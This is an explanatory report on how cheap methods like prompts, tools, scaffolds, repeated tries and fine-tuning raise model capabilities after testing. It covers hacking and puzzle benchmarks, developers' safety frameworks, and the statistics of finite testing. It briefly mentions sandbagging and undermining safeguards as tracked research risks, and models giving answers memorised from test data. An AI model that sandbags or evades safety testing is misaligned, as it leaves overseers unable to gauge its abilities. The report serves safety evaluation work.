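Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed ways of improving a model after its main training. To compare gains on different tests, they estimated the "compute-equivalent gain", which is how much more computing power a developer would have had to use in training to get the same improvement. If a small model with a calculator does as well as a model without one that took 20 times as much computing to train, the calculator's gain is 20.

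Most of the improvements they studied had a gain of more than 5 on the tests that suited them. Some examples:

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Computing per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language test | None | 5 to 50 times as much |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times as much |
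| A calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | No change |
| A scaffold that plans and learns from mistakes | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times as much |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times as much |
| Fine-tuning on carefully prepared science papers | Over 67 on maths tests | About 10% | No change |

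These estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues took the results from papers by other researchers, who may have chosen tests that favored their own methods. A gain can also look large on a test where extra training would barely have helped. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the table is a better guide to relative costs than to how much current models gain.

A new prompt changes only the model's input text, and anyone can write one. It can help a lot when the original prompt left out something important. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, tested whether models could exploit flaws in small practice programs. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored at most 0.26 out of 1, even with 20 tries. When they added a sentence telling it to look for a flaw and exploit it, the score rose to 0.72. Longer instructions are not always better. Piper's elaborate geolocation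 prompt made no clear difference in Goedecke's test. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) found that prescriptive prompts made a puzzle-solving system worse because its answers became too alike.

Tools let a model look things up or do tasks it handles badly alone. For example, o3 used them to enlarge parts of a photo and search the web. Tools usually add little to the running cost, but someone has to connect them and the model has to be good enough to use them. Glazunov and Brand found that smaller models struggled to follow the right order when fetching code, writing a program and running it.

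A scaffold organises work that takes many steps. It can make the model write a plan, test its answer by running it, and try again after a failure. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so many scaffolds also manage memory through compaction, which replaces the text from earlier in a long task with a summary. The cost of using a scaffold depends mainly on how many times it calls the model.

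Users can also pay for more computing on each task, either by letting the model work for longer or by having it start again several times. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two by using a fixed number of tokens for either one long attempt or ten short ones. Most of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose from 42% with one long attempt to 61% with ten short ones. On difficult mathematics problems that required writing and running code, it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts. Restarting loses any progress, which matters more when a solution takes many steps.

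Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can fine-tune it, and some developers offer fine-tuning to customers. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computing used in the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. They did not count the labour of preparing the data, which can cost more than the computing. Fine-tuning can greatly improve a narrow skill, as with the version of Qwen3-VL whose CAPTCHA score more than doubled.

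### How repeated tries add up

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each try, and each try is independent of the others. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so its chance of succeeding at least once is:

P(at least one success in k tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With a 2% success rate, ten tries give an 18% chance of at least one success, 35 give roughly an even chance, and 100 give about 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A skill that looks negligible when measured on single attempts can therefore be quite dependable for someone willing to keep trying.

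The price may not be much of an obstacle. The first success takes 1/p tries on average, or 50 in this example. In the hacking tests in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), a run limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. At that price, one success would cost about $500.

The formula overestimates success over repeated tries when those tries tend to succeed or fail together. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues measured this in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), using a set of school-level hacking puzzles. GPT-4 solved 47% of them in one try and 62% in ten, while the formula predicts over 99% in ten. GPT-4o rose from 30% to 50%, against a prediction of 97%.

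This happened because 47% was an average. GPT-4 could solve some puzzles almost every time and others almost never, and repeated tries improve the results little for either group. In the extreme case, a model that averages 2% always solves two tasks in every hundred and never solves the rest, so it still scores 2% after 100 tries. The formula gives the highest result possible for any given average, and the actual result is always lower when tasks differ in difficulty.

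Extra tries at a single task can also be too similar to help much. When Glazunov and Brand used a prompt that allowed no reasoning, 20 tries raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on one set of programs from 0.02 to 0.20, but Gemini 1.5 Pro's only from 0.01 to 0.02. They noticed that the GPT models varied their answers more, which made them more likely to find one that earned partial credit. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, models could submit up to 999 answers in one run. On four of the five tests, at least 92% of runs without feedback ended because the model had given essentially the same answer three times in a row.

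The other assumption is that someone can recognise a correct answer. A hundred tries at a 2% success rate produce about two right answers. If the user can't tell which are right and picks one at random, the chance of a right answer is still 2%. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 percentage points when the software told the model whether each answer was right, and only 9 when it didn't. Even the 9 points overstate the gain, because the researchers counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct. When they counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most of the tests.

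With some hazardous skills, a user can find out whether the model's answer is right by trying it. A website shows whether a CAPTCHA answer was correct, so a spammer can keep trying until one works, unless the site blocks further attempts. Users get no such feedback with photographs and unsigned texts, and asking the model again can't replace it, because Fable sometimes repeated the same wrong name every time.

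### Hacking tests that gave low scores at first

The clearest cases of a new set-up overturning an earlier estimate come from hacking. In April 2024, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues published *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, a set of security tests developed at Meta. They concluded that no language model did very well at exploiting software flaws and that the models were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence "in their present states" (quoted in Glazunov and Brand).

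Glazunov and Brand thought Meta's test was unrealistically hard because the model had to read a whole program and answer straight away, with no written reasoning. Their scaffold, Naptime, let the model reason, browse the code, run its own programs and see the results. In June 2024 they reported that the top score on one group of tasks had risen from 0.05 to 1.00. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 in a single try with Naptime, but only 0.20 in 20 tries with Meta's prompt, so most of the improvement came from the tools and the chance to reason.

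On a second group of tasks, the top score rose from 0.24 to 0.76, but part of the increase came from an error in the test that gave some programs an easy, unintended solution. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, the top score was 0.58. On the corrected test, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.26 in one try with Meta's prompt and 0.32 with the Naptime scaffold. After 20 tries, the scores were 0.32 and 0.55. Naptime therefore helped mainly when the model had repeated tries.

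Meta's scores were far too low, but its conclusion about real attacks held up better. Glazunov and Brand themselves thought such tools needed substantial progress before they could affect the daily work of security researchers. The test always included a flaw and a known place to send input, whereas real research involves working out where to look.

Turtayev and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, made a similar correction in December 2024. Earlier teams had reported that models solved 29%, 40% and 72% of the school-level puzzles. Palisade's system solved 95% with several tries, planning and better tools. These figures overstate the effect of the set-up, because the teams used different models and Palisade left out 15 of the 100 puzzles, most of which needed web pages that were no longer available. A more informative comparison is GPT-4o, which solved 30% of the same 85 puzzles with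 a basic scaffold and 83% with a better one that made it write down its reasoning before each command.

No single part of Palisade's system explains its score. Removing the planning step or the extra software lowered it from 95% to 91%, and allowing 10 steps instead of 30 lowered it to 90%. The researchers also saw a model give answers that belonged to other puzzles, which suggests that some of the puzzles were in its training data. They couldn't determine how much this mattered.

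In 2026, the size of the computing budget became the main issue. In tests with the security company Irregular, AISI found that models released since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. About 8% of AISI's tasks in this comparison went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Earlier models tended to lose track or repeat themselves, so larger budgets mostly wasted money.

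The token limit affected AISI's own published estimates. AISI tracks progress with a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. AISI noted in May 2026 that its published trend used a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) estimates that raising the limit to 50 million increases the horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to 14. The exact figure is uncertain because the longest task in the set as of May took people 12 hours, so 14 is an extrapolation. It is clearer that a higher limit lengthens the horizon, because longer tasks need more tokens and a low limit cuts off the hardest ones first. No model finished AISI's simulated attack on a whole network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

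### Puzzle tests that show how large the effect can be

Two results from puzzle tests show similar jumps, although the tests do not measure hazardous skills. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize, which runs the test, gave two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). It had used a different scaffold, which it calls a harness, for each score.

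With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness also kept the model's hidden reasoning between requests and used compaction. The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap remains when the settings match. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the other, compared with 35.2% and 96.7% with reasoning switched off.

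The better set-up also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000 for the two headline runs, so better elicitation doesn't always mean spending more. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled its score when it kept its reasoning and used compaction.

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare developers' models on equal terms, and Astra's 62.7% is the right figure for that purpose. The higher figure, 99.9%, is the one to use when asking what a user could achieve with Astra. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. When both models used that harness, Astra led by 62.7% to 7.8%.

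The other result shows what one person outside the AI companies can do. Land, an independent researcher, combined existing models into a system for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles. The system produces up to 29 answers to each puzzle by reasoning in text, looking at images and writing code. Three further model calls then compare all the reasoning and choose two final answers, the number the test allows. The system scored 72.9% at $39 per puzzle, while the best single model scored 54.2%. This selection step was important because sometimes only a few of the attempts reached the correct answer. On the public puzzles, it found seven more solutions than a majority vote would have.

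### Safety margins

A developer can allow for later improvements by acting before a model reaches the level it considers dangerous. Davidson and colleagues call this a safety buffer. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a danger threshold as met if it passed half of the tasks. 10% seems a sensible level because, by the repeated-tries formula, a model with that success rate has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 independent tries.

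A developer can also repeat its tests on a schedule. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* describes testing new models once they had used four times as much computing as the last model tested, and retesting the most capable model every three months to account for improvements in fine-tuning. A later version of the policy changed the interval to six months, according to the online discussion *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*.

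The retests matter because most of the gains that Davidson and colleagues estimated are larger than the gain from a fourfold increase in training computing. A single new method could therefore improve a model's performance on one task by more than the increase in computing that would have triggered a new test. The comparison is loose because extra training helps with many tasks, while a new method often helps with only a few.

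A developer also needs more margin when a model is closer to the threshold. In the same discussion, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team admitted that there had been "significant under-elicitation" in its tests, but argued that the risk was low because the model was still far from the thresholds. That defence was reasonable then, but it gets weaker as models become more capable. Anthropic has also rewritten its policy several times, so these rules are no longer current. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has sections on safety roadmaps, risk reports and external review.

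Testers can base a margin on measurements instead of choosing a round number. On AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling, so the success rate would be about 35% with 100 million tokens if the pattern continued. This method can forecast the effect of a larger token budget, but not of a new tool or scaffold.

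### When careful testing leaves little to gain

A developer could reply that large surprises come from careless testing. If its own testers use good tools and generous budgets, users should have little left to discover. McFadyen and colleagues' results support this for some skills. They compared the token budgets that testers usually allow with much larger ones, and averaged the gains over six models:

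| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath: advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench: tasks on a computer | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
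| HealthBench: medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The usual budgets for the two software tests were already large, so there was little left to find. On the medical test, even a budget hundreds of times larger made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program, and little when it gets no useful feedback. The figure for FrontierMath is uncertain, since the researchers used only 12 of its problems and the gain varied widely between models.

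The Astra result also partly supports the developer's reply. OpenAI had designed the features behind the higher score, and ARC Prize published both results on the day the model came out, so users didn't have to discover the better set-up months later.

A token budget that was large enough to test one model may be too small for the next. On AISI's hacking tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens. Newer models usually gained more from large budgets than older ones did, but restarting generally helped them less than it helped older ones. A tester who relies on many short attempts could therefore miss more of what a new model can do.

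Attackers can also concentrate their spending on a single task. A tester who runs 100 tasks five times each at $10 a run spends $5,000 on one model. An attacker with the same $5,000 and one target can make 500 attempts at it, and few testers will examine any single task so thoroughly. Whether the extra attempts help depends on how varied they are and whether the attacker can recognise a success.

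The developer's reply is strongest for hacking and other tracked categories, where testers have a threshold to measure against and a reason to keep improving their methods. OpenAI's framework sets no threshold for working out where a photograph was taken or identifying anonymous writers. A developer may therefore never test those skills with the careful elicitation the reply depends on.

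## How lists of threats decide what gets tested

A developer's most thorough tests start from a threat model of a disaster the developer wants to prevent. This concentrates scarce testing time on the gravest dangers, but these tests can miss a skill that plays no part in any disaster on the list.

### From a feared disaster to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses biological weapons as its worked example. The process begins with choosing a severe harm, in this case an attack by terrorists who use a model to help them make a known biological or chemical agent.

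The developer then works out the steps that lead to that harm. OpenAI, for example, divides making a biological weapon into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Roughly, the attacker has to choose an agent, get hold of it, grow enough of it, turn it into a usable form and spread it.

A novice could get stuck at any stage, so the developer looks for stages where a model would get him past the problem. OpenAI compares the model's help with what the novice could do using the tools available in 2021. Facts that anyone could look up that year add nothing, but advice on a failing laboratory procedure might, because he would have had no expert to ask. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead uses a world where the best AI models are those of 2023, so help that those models could already give does not count.

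Developers then test each step where the model might help. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers. These measure proxies for the real danger, such as answering questions about laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI can check the results with slower studies called "deep dives", in which experts probe the model or people try laboratory work with its help. To imitate a determined attacker, the testers use the model's highest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that rarely refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the testers should also fine-tune the model. Not every company commits to this much. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that twelve covered accountability but only seven covered elicitation.

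The developer also needs a threshold, the level of ability at which it must act. OpenAI has two for biology. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in making known threats. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention once connected to the right equipment.

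OpenAI decides in advance which test scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. A committee of OpenAI leaders then reviews the scores and can ask for further investigation, and the company's top leadership makes the final decision. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, and asks for a reasoned case instead. Both approaches involve judgement. When Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, it admitted that such assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

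The last step is to decide which safeguards a model needs once it reaches the threshold. Before releasing a model at High, OpenAI must protect it against misuse, for example by training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use or limiting access to trusted users. It must also secure the weights against theft. A model at Critical needs safeguards during development. When OpenAI wrote the framework, it had not specified which safeguards would be enough for a Critical biological model. The framework requires the company to halt development until it has specified them.

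### How a danger gets on the list

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets all of these criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is a causal path from the ability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach the framework's bar of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
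- **Net new:** without advanced AI, the same attacker could not have done it at that scale or cost with tools from about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

Some abilities fall short of the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI puts these in "research categories" and promises to work on threat models and better measurements for them. The five categories, none of which concerns privacy, are acting alone over long periods, sandbagging, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and help with nuclear or radiological weapons.

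The closest precedent for a privacy category is persuasion. As with loss of privacy, much of the damage is spread thinly over many people. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, arguing that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions and that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. It still prohibits the use of its products to manipulate political views, and it investigates influence operations.

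The company's recent plans show no sign of a privacy category. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document relating its practices to Californian and European rules, but said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced in August that the framework would change, is about monitoring, alignment and the security of the company's own research systems.

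Anthropic's policy sets four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for new types that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Another covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage. The last covers models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, in AI and in fields such as weapons development. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

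Anthropic's policy is meant for catastrophic risks, which it describes as the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". To keep this policy focused, Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. The policy does mention privacy, but as a reason to withhold parts of a published risk report.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also addresses severe risks from the "high-impact capabilities" of advanced models. According to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, an undated outside summary, the previous version covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, the acceleration of AI research, and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework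 v3.1* explains that the current version merges the last two. It also criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) updated its announcement of the framework to say it was adding a new type of threshold, the "Tracked Capability Level", in certain domains. The new threshold lets the company follow dangers already on its list more closely, but it does not add privacy to that list.

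### The European code's second list

Of the four, only the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, provides a way to include privacy risks. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models, and the *Statement from the Chairs and Vice-Chairs* gives o3 as an example. The final code came out in July 2025, too late to affect the tests OpenAI ran before releasing o3 in April.

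Developers who sign the code must assess a fixed list of "systemic risks", which includes cyberattacks and the manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions. They must also look for other risks their own model might pose. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that they do this by considering broad types of risk, including risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. EU law treats privacy and the protection of personal data as fundamental rights, so a developer could identify deanonymization this way, but would still have to decide that the risk was systemic.

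Early drafts treated risks to fundamental rights as core systemic risks. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the third draft moved them to a category that applied only if a developer found such a risk. The drafters reasoned that developers cannot know all the ways other companies will use a model, so the companies that build products with it should be responsible for rights violations. Human rights groups called this a downgrade.

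The drafters' reason makes sense for something like a recruitment tool, which another company builds on top of a model. It fits the cases here poorly, because the developers offered their models directly to users. People found o3's geolocation skill in OpenAI's own app, and Piper first got Claude to name her in Anthropic's chatbot.

The table compares the four lists. The entry for Google DeepMind uses the domains of version 3.0, with the merger made in version 3.1.

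| Document | Dangers it lists | Standard for listing | Privacy and identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | All five criteria, including severe harm | In neither the tracked nor the research categories |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Known and new chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Catastrophic risk | No threshold; other policies cover lesser harms |
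| Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Severe risk from high-impact abilities | Not among these domains |
| EU code, safety chapter (July 2025) | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; manipulation; loss of control | Systemic risk | Not on the fixed list; possible through the search for other risks |

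The lists all include biological weapons. The EU and Google DeepMind also include manipulation, which OpenAI dropped. These organisations had access to much the same public research, so the difference probably comes from what they count as a severe harm and whose job they think it is to prevent it.

### A practical skill inside a listed danger

Tests for a listed danger may still miss an important skill. A model could pass an exam on how viruses replicate but be unable to help someone work out why their cell cultures keep dying. This kind of practical knowledge often determines whether a laboratory experiment works.

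The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) directly measures knowledge of laboratory methods and of how to find out why an experiment has gone wrong. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions. They left out explicitly hazardous material, but a person making a weapon would need much of the same knowledge. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an AI model called Beam, the full test has 279 questions, 172 of which require an image. Human experts scored 21.1% on the other 107. The report places Beam among the highest-performing models on the test.

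The experts' low score shows how difficult the questions are. A model that beats it could give useful advice to someone stuck on a laboratory problem, but the test cannot show whether a novice could follow that advice. The *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges that the test measures knowledge relevant to the risk, not whether a model could help someone carry out a biological attack from start to finish.

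The same report includes the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers similar laboratory problems but only for pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential as weapons. This test follows the threat model more closely, but the virology test is broader, so it can detect general laboratory skill that would help with a pathogen nobody had thought to include.

Because biology is on OpenAI's list, the company can treat a high score on a biology test as evidence of whether a model has reached its High threshold, and its committee can then ask for a deep dive or require safeguards. Finding a stranger's home from a photo is not on the list, so if a researcher shows that a model can do it, OpenAI has no threshold to compare the result with.

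### What the launch documents covered

The next table compares the four skills with the lists and the system cards. "Not found" means that we found no published test of the skill at that launch, though the card may still contain one.

| Skill | In a tracked category? | Tested in the system card at release? | Who reported it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geolocation | No | GPT-4V (2023): yes. o3 (April 2025): not found. | OpenAI, 2023; Jay and colleagues, February 2025; ChatGPT users, April 2025 |
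| CAPTCHA solving | No, although OpenAI's 2023 card put it under cybersecurity | GPT-4V (2023): yes, but without a success rate in the text | OpenAI, September 2023 |
| Account linking | No | Not found; the skill came from combining several models in a scaffold, so no single launch card applies | Staab and colleagues for inferring personal details, October 2023; Lermen and colleagues for the full skill, February 2026 |
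| Author identification | No | Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026): not found | Kelsey Piper, April 2026 |

The system card for GPT-4V reports tests of two of the four skills, CAPTCHA solving and geolocation. Neither skill would be enough to meet one of today's thresholds. Geolocation has no threshold. To reach OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity, a model must automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. Solving a CAPTCHA might be one small step in such an attack. The GPT-4V tests show that developers sometimes measure lesser harms even when no tracked category requires it.

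However, the framework doesn't require OpenAI to repeat such a test for the next model. Only for tracked categories does the company have to test each major model again and publish the scope of its testing. For geolocation, OpenAI judged in 2023 that its model could generally identify a city at best, but newer models and tools could make that judgement out of date.

OpenAI issued the current version of its framework on 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3, and named o3 as an example of a model the framework covers. It had therefore committed to testing o3 for help with biological weapons, which few users would ever ask about. Users were trying geolocation for fun within two days, but OpenAI had made no commitment to test o3 for that.

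### Are privacy harms too small to list?

Developers have good reason to keep their lists short, because they have little time to test even for the dangers already listed. Anthropic's review of its first year under its policy found that some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. One round of tests had also finished three days late. Anthropic lengthened the interval between rounds to six months, partly to avoid rushing the work. Adding more dangers to the list could have made the existing tests worse.

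The possible harms also differ greatly in scale. OpenAI says a model at its Critical level for biology could contribute to millions of deaths. If testers have one more week before a launch, they should probably spend it on an unclear result in biology rather than on testing whether the model can tell where holiday photos were taken. OpenAI gives much the same reason for its high bar.

But scarcity is a weaker excuse for leaving out a cheap test. Desai and colleagues spent about $2,700 on their main tests of author identification, and Li's attempts to identify 24 scientists cost less than $12 in total. These figures cover computing but not the researchers' time, which is probably the larger expense. Still, outsiders have now designed the tests, and a developer could reuse their methods on texts the model has not seen in training, without a laboratory or people with security clearances.

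Account linking also comes closer to meeting OpenAI's criteria than its absence from the framework might suggest. It could plausibly lead to severe harm, since a violent government could use it to find its critics. Researchers can measure it, as Lermen and colleagues did. It is arguably net new, because OpenAI's criterion takes account of scale and cost, and nobody in 2021 could search whole forums this way for a few dollars a person. The harm is also hard to undo, since people cannot become anonymous again once a stalker or the police know who they are.

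CAPTCHA solving is a much weaker example than account linking. Cheap services that paid people to solve the puzzles existed before 2021, so a model adds little, and a website can switch to another defence. Author identification comes closer to account linking, though there is less evidence that it works on people trying to hide.

The remaining criterion is severity. Suppose being identified costs the average victim $10,000, perhaps because they have to move house or lose their job. It would then take 20 million victims to cause $200 billion in damage. If one victim in 10,000 were killed or gravely injured, the same 20 million would include 2,000 such cases, which is about where OpenAI's other measure of severe harm begins. These rates are invented, but they show that the defenders of short lists are right that ordinary stalking and harassment would have to become extremely common to reach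 the bar.

A single government could reach OpenAI's bar with far fewer victims. Suppose it ran an agent on 100,000 accounts that had criticised it and got a name for 3.4% of them, the rate at which Wen and Li accepted names from Anthropic's interviews. At the $1 to $4 per attempt that Lermen and colleagues paid, it would have 3,400 names for at most $400,000. If it tortured or killed those people, the harm would meet the bar even if some of the names were wrong. The weak point in this threat model is that the government may not need the AI much. It can often demand names from a website or phone company, so a model would help it most against people who post on foreign sites.

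This scenario shows that someone could write a threat model for account linking in the same form as the one for biological weapons, though it does not prove that account linking belongs in a tracked category. The hard question would be how much help the model adds, which a developer could study.

Another way to deal with small harms is to count how many people they could reach. In March 2025, while experts were still drafting the EU code, the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) made this argument to Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology. It compared the AI Act with EU law on large online platforms and argued that once the authorities have designated a model as posing systemic risk, its risks to public health, safety or fundamental rights are already significant because of their reach or effects. The letter concluded that the code should not narrow these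 risks further by severity.

This standard would include privacy skills, since a chatbot can offer the same skill to hundreds of millions of people. But nearly any misuse of a popular chatbot has a wide reach, so the standard would also include almost everything else and give testers little help in deciding what to do first. If they studied every such risk in depth and set a formal threshold for each, they would have less time for biological weapons.

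Developers can test a skill without giving it a full evaluation. If they had run a cheap automated test of geolocation or author identification on each major model and published the results in its system card, the public would have known how good o3 and Claude Opus 4.7 were at these skills on the day each came out. Such tests work only for skills that somebody has already thought of. Finding the others takes an open-ended search by testers who do not start from a list.

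## How much a finite round of testing can rule out

Testers can try only a limited number of prompts, and users soon send far more. Suppose a model does something harmful in response to one prompt in 100,000, and its testers try 10,000 prompts picked at random from the kind users will send. The chance that at least one triggers the behaviour is 1 − 0.99999^10,000, or about 9.5%, so the testers will probably miss it. If users then send 100 million prompts, the behaviour will appear about 1,000 times. The testers would have needed about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

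For a narrow skill, the chance that a random prompt calls for it is often lower than the chance that the model succeeds when asked. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 asks where a photo was taken, and the model gives a precise answer to one in 100 of those. Precise answers then appear in one prompt in 100,000, as before. Testers who decide to try photos need only about 300 of them for a 95% chance of seeing a precise answer, compared with about 300,000 random prompts. Targeted testing is therefore far more efficient, provided that somebody has thought of the skill to test.

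### What a clean result proves

If 10,000 tests turn up nothing, the behaviour may be absent or rare. Statisticians use the rule of three to work out how common it could still be. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so after n clean tests the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n.

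| Clean tests | Upper bound on the rate | Occurrences this allows in 100 million prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

These are upper bounds, and the true number could be zero. But to lower the bound to one occurrence, the developer would have to run three tests for every use the prediction covers. Showing that the skill exists takes much less work, since one success that luck or a leaked answer can't explain is enough.

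### Estimating what nobody has reported yet

The rule of three applies to one behaviour that the testers can name. Good–Turing estimation deals with discoveries of any kind. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen before:

P(next one is new) ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (total observations)

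Suppose users have sent a developer 200 reports of surprising skills, and 30 of these describe a skill that no other report mentions. The next report then has about a 15% chance of describing a new skill. This is because a report picked at random from the 200, if it had arrived last, would have been new only if no other report described the same skill, which is true of 30 of them.

Chance alone could move this figure by about five percentage points either way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that the error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of reports, so halving it takes about four times as many.

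Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose using the method to decide when software is ready for release. They argue that it errs on the side of caution, and on average it did in their simulations. With 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the mean estimate of the chance of meeting an unseen bug was 29.3%, and the true chance was 27.7%. But a developer has only one set of reports, and the estimate was too low in 47% of these simulations, so "upper bound" is too strong a name when there are few reports.

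The method also needs reports from separate encounters. If a developer keeps a list with one entry per skill, every skill appears once and the estimate is a meaningless 100%. A social media trend can make the estimate too low. If 800 people copied a popular post about geolocation and reported the same thing, the total number of reports would rise to 1,000 and the estimate would fall to 3%, although nobody had searched more widely.

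The estimate also doesn't show how many skills remain or how harmful they are. A 15% chance could come from one fairly common skill or from thousands of rare ones. Two teams working separately can get a rough count by comparing what they found. If each team finds 20 skills and 5 are the same, the second team has found a quarter of the first team's skills. If it also found a quarter of all the skills, there are about 80, and the two teams have seen 35 of them. This count will be too low if both teams notice the same obvious skills and miss the same obscure ones, which is likely if they have similar backgrounds.

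### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that usually gets a refusal may occasionally get a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used this variation to predict failures that had not appeared in testing (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025).

The first step is to measure each test prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour. One way is to collect many answers to the prompt. A quicker way is to calculate how likely the model is to write one particular harmful sentence. Even if no prompt produces the behaviour during testing, some will have had a higher chance of doing so than others.

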